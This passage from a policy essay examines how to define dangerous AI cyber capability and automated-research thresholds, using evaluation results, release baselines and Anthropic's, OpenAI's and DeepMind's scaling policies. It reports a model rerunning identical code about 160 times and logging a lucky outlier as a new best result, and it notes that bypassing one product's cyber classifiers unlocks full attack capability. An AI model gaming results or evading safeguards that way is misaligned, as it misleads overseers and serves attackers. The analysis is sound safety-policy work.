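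Luck matters even more under Campbell's completion rule, since he doesn't say how often a system must succeed. A model that finishes the range 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.9 to the tenth power), while a model that finishes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of finishing at least once. So the weaker model could be at Red while the stronger one is not. Kimi K3's single success is enough for Red, but another ten attempts might have produced none.

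The range is also much easier to attack than a real, defended network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and there is a deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that this result does not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who can afford more tokens might do better against the same network.

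### GPT-5.5 against two baselines

Campbell leaves open which models count as the previous generation, and GPT-5.5 shows how much depends on the answer.

If the baseline is set at February 2026, the best result on "The Last Ones" is Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps, with no completed attempt. GPT-5.5 completed the range two or three times in ten, so it clearly exceeds the baseline. Mythos Preview does too, so judged by this test, both models belong in the class.

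If the baseline is rolling, meaning the best model announced before the one being assessed, the definition excludes GPT-5.5. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, about three weeks before AISI reported on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 first had two completions, compared with three for the earlier Mythos checkpoint, and later had three, compared with six for the newer checkpoint. Comparing GPT-5.5's later result with the earlier checkpoint would give a tie at three, which is enough for Red on a test-by-test count because Campbell accepts a score that equals the old ceiling.

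Mythos Preview can hardly be called an earlier generation than GPT-5.5, because two companies were developing similar models at the same time and one announced first. A rolling baseline makes GPT-5.5's status depend on which model was announced first. If OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5 a month earlier, it would have been a large step beyond Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview would have had to beat GPT-5.5.

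Excluding GPT-5.5 would also defeat much of the purpose of the class. Campbell includes the access indicator because wide availability makes a capable system more dangerous. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, summarised AISI's finding by saying that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but, unlike Mythos, was already available to anyone. A rolling baseline would therefore include Mythos on capability, despite its restricted access, while excluding a comparable model that is on general sale.

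His completion rule avoids this result because it works like a pinned baseline. GPT-5.5 finished a long range in an independent evaluation, so it is at Red even if another company's model did better. This rule handles later models better than anything else in the capability indicator.

Rolling baselines also cause problems among the strongest models. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the simulated network has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the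 older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6 Astra is a large step beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, so it passes a rolling baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra cannot exceed GPT-6 Astra's success rate, which was already perfect, but it was much faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more than twice as many attempts with the newer model. A baseline of success rates alone would not reflect this improvement.

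Zero Energy's results also have limits. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and one of the main Windows defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The models still had no login credentials and had to find the rest of the route themselves.

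Zero Energy poses a different problem for Campbell's completion rule. He asks for a range that used to take human experts tens of hours, but Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the range's design and found no complete route to the goal. It is therefore hard to say how long an expert would take. Taken literally, the rule could give more weight to the easier range simply because AISI has estimated a human time for it.

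### Which skills jumped

"The Last Ones" is one range, and Campbell's other route to Red requires results on five tests. Epoch AI made the broadest public comparison by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (90% interval: one to five months).

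The jump was clearest in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. AISI's ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench accounted for much of the rise in the index. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and ExploitGym uses 898 flaws from a wider set of software. In SCONE-Bench, models attack smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money. Anthropic's own tests also showed that Mythos Preview could often build an attack that let it run any code it liked on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

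Some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because some testers had used the weaker Mythos checkpoint and because several benchmarks, including Cybench, were so close to saturation that even a much better model could score only slightly higher. The difference was clearer on newer, harder benchmarks.

Epoch found much weaker evidence of a jump in vulnerability discovery, or finding flaws in the first place. No unsaturated benchmark measured this skill in source code, so Epoch looked at flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its model, and companies were suddenly spending far more on finding flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had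 spent as much on searching with them.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a useful test because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The browser maker Mozilla was more impressed and judged the model as capable as elite security researchers, although it didn't find entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors were good too. The main advantages of Mythos Preview may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

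This supports part of AISLE's objection, since discovery was the skill on which AISLE had tested small models. It also shows that "exceeds the previous generation" needs to specify a skill. A definition based on exploit development would have clearly separated Mythos Preview from earlier models, while one based on discovery would have left its status in doubt. Campbell refers to cyber-relevant performance in general and relies on his list of tests to make that precise.

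The public evidence that Epoch collected isn't enough to apply the count of five to the model that partners received. Epoch's fifteen benchmarks include AISI's ranges, Cybench and CTI-REALM from Campbell's suite, but not AIRTBench or PACEbench. For CTI-REALM, Epoch had a result only from the earlier Mythos checkpoint. An assessor would have had to run at least three of the tests to apply the count. Of Campbell's two routes to Red, an assessor could check only the completion of a range from Epoch's results.

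### An open-weight model a year later

In April 2027, a laboratory might release the kind of open-weight successor that Campbell expects. If it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, it would match the stronger Mythos checkpoint's result from a year earlier.

The new model is well inside the class on capability if the baseline is fixed at early 2026, but outside it if the baseline is rolling, because the models just before it include GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved a much harder range every time. Yet the new model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the developer cannot withdraw it. It is more dangerous to a small company with a weak network than Mythos Preview was, because only vetted partners could use Mythos Preview.

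One argument for letting the standard rise is that defenders also get better tools. If most companies have fixed the weaknesses that a Mythos-level model can exploit, such a model is less dangerous in 2027 than it would have been in 2026. A baseline that never changes ignores this and will eventually include models that can do little harm. But the reason for raising the threshold should then be improved defences, because the best model of 2027 could be far more capable than Mythos while many companies still run the same vulnerable software.

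Kimi K3 already comes close to the imagined case. It averaged 17 steps, just above Opus 4.6's 16, and its one completion puts it past a baseline fixed at February 2026. A rolling baseline easily excludes it, because the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI nevertheless concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access. AISI had said almost the same of Mythos Preview in April.

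The two models were still far from equal. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved full control over the code a target runs, while the most capable models did so on 20 of 41 flaws on average. Whether Kimi K3 satisfies the capability indicator therefore depends on how Campbell's ambiguous summary table is read. It does if completing a long range is enough. If a system must also produce working exploits, Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, although ExploitBench doesn't exactly test that condition, which requires exploits against patched software.

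How soon open-weight models catch up with the frontier depends on which tasks are used to compare them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did well on the short tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range, although Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had never been among the leading models on cyber.

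The longer lag is more relevant to Campbell's class, which concerns sustained attacks, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it is based on few ranges. AISI also cannot tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. If they lost track, a better scaffold might close part of the gap without a new model.

A later estimate by Epoch AI is close to AISI's upper figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Campbell's illustrative scenario assumes a lag of about three months, a central estimate from other researchers, who put the upper end at about 22 months on some benchmarks. The newer measurements suggest that three months was too short, at least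 for cyberattack. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

If open-weight models kept to a lag of four to seven months, they would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 clearly had not matched it in July. Diario TI reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the ability shown on Zero Energy during 2027.

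The lag between open-weight and closed models also determines which baselines can include an open-weight model. Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed ones by *l* months, the best closed models improve steadily, and a rule compares each new model with the best that existed *g* months earlier. An open-weight model then exceeds the baseline only if *l* < *g*, or *l* + *m* < *g* if the rule also requires a lead worth *m* months of progress. With a lag of four to seven months, a baseline three months old excludes every open-weight model, however dangerous they all become. A baseline twelve months old includes the leading ones if the required lead is less than five months. Anyone who wants a rolling baseline that can include open-weight models therefore has to set it well behind the newest release.

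### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's June releases are harder to classify by the access indicator because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 but makes Fable 5 widely available with safeguards against cyberattack.

Those safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports in the system card for the two products that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 in areas where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 where they do. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks that resembles a cyber range, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. If the classifiers catch everything they should, Fable 5 would therefore score less than half as high as Mythos 5 on this kind of task.

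On a strict reading, neither product is Mythos-class. Mythos 5 meets the capability indicator, at least against a baseline fixed at early 2026, but it fails the access indicator as long as only approved users can reach it. Against a rolling baseline that includes Mythos Preview, even its capability is doubtful, because Epoch describes the improvement as modest. Fable 5 meets the access indicator but probably fails the capability indicator. It might pass against a baseline fixed at Opus 4.6, since Opus 4.8 is a newer model and could be better at attacks, but it would not pass against one that includes Mythos Preview.

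This is a defensible result for a class of *systems*. A company that sells a powerful model only with working safeguards has made a less dangerous product, and a definition that ignored those safeguards would give the company no reason to add them. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so someone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers can use it as if it were Mythos 5, without Anthropic's approval.

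Campbell's access indicator covers unauthorised ways of reaching a restricted system. Anyone could already use Fable 5, so tricking a classifier changes the capability available to a person, not their access. The definition can deal with this only if the assessor tests capability while trying to defeat the safeguards, which Campbell doesn't specify.

Evaluators usually avoid the problem by turning the safeguards off. UK AISI and CAISI did so for the American models they compared with Kimi K3, to measure the most those models could do. AISI did the same with both Astra models on Zero Energy. This is a sensible way to study a model, but the results describe a system that ordinary customers cannot buy. The next table applies the capability and access indicators to real models, with capability measured against a baseline fixed at February 2026.

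| System | Capability with safeguards off | Capability as users receive it | Available outside a vetted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | yes | yes | no |
| Mythos 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Fable 5 | yes | doubtful | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | uncertain | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | uncertain | yes |
| Kimi K3 | yes, narrowly | yes, narrowly | yes |

If assessors measure capability with safeguards off, Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 all satisfy both indicators. If they measure the product as sold, only Kimi K3 certainly does, although it is much weaker than the other three. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests, and anyone who has the weights can remove them. The strict reading therefore makes one of the least capable candidates the clearest member, which is surprising for a class named after Mythos. The result can still make sense,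 because a moderately capable model that nobody controls may be more dangerous than a stronger one behind good safeguards.

The remaining three indicators depend on how someone deploys the model. AISI's agent satisfied the scaffold and autonomy indicators, but it didn't demonstrate persistence because the model carried nothing over from one attempt to the next. Even a model that completed "The Last Ones" every time would not show all five properties in that test. Kimi K3 meets all five indicators only when someone runs it in an agent that remembers earlier sessions, and GPT-5.5 only in a product that includes such an agent.

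### Naming the product instead

A rule can avoid all these measurements by naming the models it covers. The US export-control order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, which the government has since lifted, did this. A company that receives such an order only has to check whether its product is on the list, without asking which generation came before or whether an evaluator switched off the safeguards. This is a considerable advantage in an emergency, when officials want to act within days.

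Product names don't reliably indicate capability. Two checkpoints were both called "Mythos Preview", but one finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and the other in six. AISI cited this difference when it noted that large jumps in ability don't always require a new release. A rule that named only Mythos 5 would leave out Fable 5, which has the same weights. Adding Fable 5 would mean that the rule covered a product with cyber safeguards in the same way as one without them. A list of Anthropic's products would also exclude GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, regardless of their capabilities.

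Officials could add names to the list as new models appear. But to decide which ones to add, they would have to test each model against some standard, which means answering the same questions about baselines, safeguards and access in private. It would be better to publish the standard and use the list to announce the results. Developers could then see in advance what would put a model on the list, and companies that only buy or resell models could still look up a name.

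## Thresholds set against the earlier pace of AI progress

Campbell's capability indicator compares a new model's abilities with those of its predecessors. For automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of building better AI systems, three companies instead compare how fast AI is improving with how fast it improved in an earlier period.

The fear is a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that this would also worsen other dangers by leaving defences less time to catch up with each new model. They try to estimate expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but consider this infeasible for automated research because nothing like it has happened before. Ordinary tests have also stopped helping. Anthropic previously used a suite of research tasks to show that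 its models fell short, but Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat the top human thresholds on all of them.

### Three wordings

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second route is itself a joint definition with two conditions:

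- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling (as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity), so that even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

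"Double" refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of that growth into one, which multiplies effective compute by 81.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, requires a larger speedup over a shorter period. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities.

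Google DeepMind's threshold applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development, so that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company gives no number for this acceleration. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced this version of the policy in September 2025. Google updated their announcement in April 2026, but Anterola and colleagues still quoted the September wording in July.

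| Company and version | Required pace | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | double | the pace expected without AI help, and the fastest extended pace seen without it | automation plausibly explains much of the doubling |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | five times, for several months | equivalent progress in 2024 | the model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "substantially" faster | historical rates | use of the model leads to the faster progress |

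All three companies require both faster progress and a link to AI. Anthropic states the link as a separate condition, while OpenAI expresses it with the word "causing".

Anthropic also uses the threshold to define a "highly capable" model. It promises that if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

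### Anthropic's changing baseline

Anthropic has rewritten the comparison twice in 2026. In February it used a fixed baseline, asking whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace of progress. The April wording also replaced the named years with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly, which nobody can observe once AI is contributing.

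The July version also compares progress with the fastest rate previously observed. Suppose an index of capabilities once rose by 16 points a year without AI help. As easy ideas run out, the pace would have fallen to eight points, but AI tools keep it at 16. This meets the first condition under the April wording, because progress is twice what it would otherwise have been. It does not meet the condition under the July wording, which also requires the pace to be twice the earlier rate, or 32 points a year.

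Anthropic made this change deliberately. It says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and argues that if other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, the best forecast may be that progress continues at the same speed. This is a fair reading of the danger, but the company in the example would fall outside the class even though it would depend on AI for half its progress. Its progress could also speed up abruptly if the other factors stopped slowing it down.

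The July text also tightened the second condition. The trend must now seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could". Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, and they came as Anthropic's models were getting closer to it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

### One scale from many tests

To show that the pace of AI progress has doubled, a company needs a measure that covers several years. A single benchmark rarely stays useful that long, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

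The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and steepness *a* for each benchmark, so that the predicted scores fit the known ones as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Two invented benchmarks, both with a steepness of 0.15, show how the index continues after one of them saturates.

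| Model's capability | Score on a test of difficulty 130 | Score on a test of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 82% | 18% |
| 160 | 99% | 82% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 95% |

Between 160 and 170, scores on the easier test barely change, but scores on the harder one still differ between models. Because some models have scores on both tests, the method can place the tests on the same scale without anyone judging their difficulty by hand, though people still have to keep adding harder tests.

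Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain should represent an equal advance anywhere on the scale. The index has no maximum, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch fits all the data together, so a model's score can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models.

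The index also has weaknesses as a basis for a threshold. Developers can train for its benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A highly specialised model may also score low despite being excellent in its own field. This matters less for a threshold based on the pace of progress than for one based on skill, because a model that is very good at AI research but weak at everything else should still make its successors improve faster.

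With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It applies Epoch's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have been run on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two groups are only loosely connected and AECI scores cannot be compared with Epoch's. The internal benchmarks give Anthropic more data on its own models, but outsiders cannot recalculate the scores.

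### A common threshold

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that all three companies had already implicitly accepted and that an auditor could check. They began by comparing Anthropic's doubling with OpenAI's factor of five.

If one year of progress at the normal pace counts as one unit, a company that moves at twice that pace for a year gains one extra unit. A company that moves at five times the normal pace for *m* months gains (5 − 1) × *m*/12, or *m*/3, extra units. The two gains are equal if *m* is three, which is how the paper interprets OpenAI's "several months". The result is the same if progress compounds, because the calculation then applies to the exponents. The calculation assumes that the pace in 2024 was the same as the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

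The paper therefore proposes a common threshold, which a model crosses if it causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. A company that progressed at five times the trend rate for three months and then returned to trend for nine would make two years' progress in one. So a company that crosses the common threshold will normally also double its progress over the year, unless its pace later falls below trend.

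A company can stay below the fivefold threshold and still progress very quickly. If it moved at four times the normal pace indefinitely, it would make four years' progress every year without ever reaching the threshold. This is acceptable for a minimum standard, which is the intended use, because companies can adopt stricter ones, but the threshold would be a poor early warning.

To measure the pace, they compare a company's newest frontier model with one of its earlier ones. A frontier model here is one that scored higher than everything the company had released before. If *C*ₙ is the newest model's score, *t*ₙ its release date, and *n* − *k* refers to the frontier model *k* releases earlier, the rate of improvement is:

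*r* = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋ₖ) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋ₖ)

The company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate *r*₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. If releases are closer together than that, the comparison goes back to the most recent model that is at least three months older. Without this minimum, small errors could look like enormous acceleration. For example, a one-point gain between models released a week apart would amount to 52 points a year.

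### The calculation for Mythos Preview

The paper applies the formula to Mythos Preview using AECI scores rather than Epoch's. The scores were read from a chart in Anthropic's system card, so they are slightly imprecise.

Mythos Preview scored 161 and came out on 7 April 2026. Opus 4.6, the previous frontier model, had come out only 61 days earlier, so the comparison goes back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out on 24 November 2025. The gain is 16 points in 134 days:

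*r* = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.58 points a year

For the baseline, the authors use the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also 16 points but took 357 days:

*r*₀ = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.36 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of just over 175. An error of one point in its 16-point gain would change the ratio only to 2.5 or 2.8, so reading the scores from a chart does not seriously affect the result.

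The choice of comparison model matters much more. The paper also uses Opus 4.6 for comparison, ignoring the three-month minimum. The last row of the table extends the paper's method to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

| Earlier model | Gain to Mythos Preview | Days between releases | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 53.85 | 3.29 |
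| Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 407 | 20.63 | 1.26 |

None of these ratios reaches five. Whether they reach two, the threshold in Anthropic's policy, depends on the period measured. Progress was more than twice as fast as the baseline over the last two or four months before the release, but only about a quarter faster over the last 13 months. Anthropic explains "double" as two years' progress in one, which suggests measuring over a year. But its policy also covers a doubling that the company expects, and someone who believed that the recent pace would last could reasonably have expected one.

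### Why the baseline period stays fixed

The proposal requires *r*₀ to be measured over a fixed period, because a rolling baseline would rise with the acceleration it is meant to detect. Suppose an index rises by 16 points in one year, then by 32, 64 and 128 points in the next three. Progress is always twice as fast as in the year before, so a rule with a rolling baseline would never register a factor of five. Compared with the first year, however, progress is four times as fast in the third year and eight times as fast in the fourth.

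The right baseline period is less obvious. A long one, such as 2018 to 2024, includes more models and gives a more precise trend. But if progress had already sped up by 2024, using that year alone would give a higher baseline, and a threshold of five times that baseline would be harder to reach.

Any baseline period a company chooses should end before AI began to contribute much to the work. The paper's baseline does this fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the same month Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day were constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

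Even when the baseline period is fixed, the baseline value can change, because refitting the index with new tests can change the scores of old models. An auditor therefore has to recalculate the baseline from the same version of the index as the new score.

Anthropic's July wording is less secure in this respect, because the fastest extended rate "in the absence of significant AI contributions" can rise if a new burst of progress is counted as human work. Anthropic has already described the gains behind Mythos Preview that way. If it counted Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as three generations without significant AI help, the fastest rate would be 43.58 points a year on the paper's figures. Doubling that would require about 87 points a year, more than the 82 points at which the supposedly weaker common threshold applies. Anthropic could prevent this by publishing which run of releases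 it uses and the rate it found.

### Was the acceleration due to AI?

Anthropic's measured ratio of 2.66 depended on where it split the trend. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its frontier models up to a chosen model and another from that model to Mythos Preview, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three models it tried as the breakpoint. It was therefore uncertain whether the first condition was met, and most of the argument concerned the second.

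Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that the model, when used at work, did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model reran identical code in about 160 further experiments to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold.

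Anthropic interviewed the people involved to find out what caused the acceleration, and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are sensitive. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

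Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though individual answers varied widely. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also needs compute to test ideas at scale. It thought doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, roughly fortyfold.

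That figure depends heavily on how much a shortage of compute holds research back. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a forum post that measures AI help against the tools available in January 2023, makes a rougher estimate. It assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from software and that limited compute cancels a quarter of the gain from faster work. Labour that is *L* times faster then speeds up overall progress by a factor of:

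2/5 × (0.75 × (*L* − 1) + 1) + 3/5

Tripling labour gives 1.6 times the progress. If we take the staff's estimate at face value, quadrupling labour gives 1.9 times the progress, and doubling progress takes only about 4.3 times the labour. Both estimates put Mythos Preview below the threshold, one far below and the other just below. People may well overestimate how much a tool helps them, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. But reasonable assumptions put the required gain anywhere from fourfold to fortyfold, so a productivity survey cannot establish whether the model reached the threshold.

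Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7, a weaker model released after Mythos Preview, was about one point above the earlier trend, while Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as still well below its human engineers in AI research and development. In its August risk report, quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company found that the pace of AI progress had still not doubled, but it was less confident in this than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research.

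By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is compatible with the June verdict, since a model can write code quickly while people decide what is worth building. But the increase makes it harder to argue that AI contributed little to any recent gain.

Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the company's earlier report, from February, which argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR saw some non-public material but still did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

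Anthropic and Anterola's group disagree about whether a threshold should require identifying the cause of faster progress. Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop, but hiring or a larger computing budget could also trigger a threshold based only on pace. The paper suggests checking the cause by looking for a matching jump in training compute, or for unusually fast gains on tests of AI research. It adds that faster progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever the cause, because dangers such as cyberattacks grow with it.

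Each position suits a different purpose. A hospital has equally little time to repair its software whether AI or a bigger budget produced the new model, but only AI-driven progress is likely to keep accelerating by itself. A company could commission an outside review whenever the pace doubles, and require the doubling to be attributed to AI only for the most burdensome safeguards. If the definition strictly requires both a faster pace and AI as its cause, the company can use its private judgement about the cause to override a public measurement of the pace.

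### A threshold that looks backward

Mythos Preview's score reflects work done before it existed, so any rise caused by AI would have come from earlier models. Its own effect appears only in the scores of its successors. Anthropic used this as another reason for its verdict.

Anterola and colleagues accept the delay. If progress has already sped up without the newest model, it will probably speed up further once that model is in use. Crossing the threshold is therefore conservative evidence, which makes the threshold a suitable minimum for every company to accept.

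This is a good reply to a company that thinks the threshold is too strict, but not to someone who wants a warning. If AI progresses at five times the normal pace for three months, 15 months of ordinary progress will have occurred before anyone can declare a crossing. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, puts the delay at about three years of progress, or roughly seven months at that pace. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement or "several months", and that OpenAI used no external evaluators for self-improvement in its report on GPT-5.5.

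The post proposes stopping when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has reached two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This threshold would base the warning on ability instead of the past pace of progress, but the Anterola paper describes METR's measure as close to saturation by May 2026, with only a few tasks left that frontier models could not do.

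Anthropic could also reduce the delay by acting on a forecast, which its words "observe or expect" allow. This would work only if the company applied its backward-looking argument consistently. If a sharp rise before model A is not evidence about A, it should at least count as evidence about the models that helped build A, which Anthropic may still be using.

### Release dates

A company can lower its measured pace by delaying a release. If Mythos Preview had scored 176 instead of 161 when it was released on 7 April, it would have gained 31 points in 134 days, a ratio of about 5.2, and crossed the threshold. Releasing it 61 days later with the same score would have lowered the ratio to about 3.5.

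Anterola and colleagues recognise the problem and would prefer to use the date on which a model became available inside the company or finished training. Because companies don't always publish these dates, they suggest that outside auditors may have to observe capabilities directly. Doing so would be worth the effort here, because a model can speed up research before any customer uses it. Axios reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal system it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. A threshold that counts only released models would leave out Model 2's score, even if Anthropic's researchers used the model every day.

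### The choice of tests

The choice of benchmarks can also make an index show acceleration. If a company adds benchmarks on which its new model is unusually good, the slope rises. Anthropic calls this its greatest uncertainty. Most of the company's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could determine the model's score precisely.

Anthropic removed groups of tests and models and found that the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. To estimate error bars, it refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview remained quite large, and Anthropic concluded that the size of the upward bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

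Anterola and colleagues reply that the slope of Epoch's index has been fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. They need only the rate of change, so a test can be useful even if it leaves out important parts of real work. This is more reassuring about the baseline, where many tests overlap, than about the newest model, whose score depends on the few tests it hasn't nearly solved. Anterola and colleagues themselves want a fresh check whenever someone adds a benchmark.

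Scaffolds and computing budgets create a similar difficulty. If a better scaffold would help only the newest models, testing them without it understates the acceleration, so a result that still crosses the threshold would be convincing. If it would help older models too, the baseline may change, and someone has to retest them. Publishing the tests and settings before a new model is ready would at least stop a company from choosing them after seeing the model's score.

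## Company thresholds for cyberattack and biological weapons

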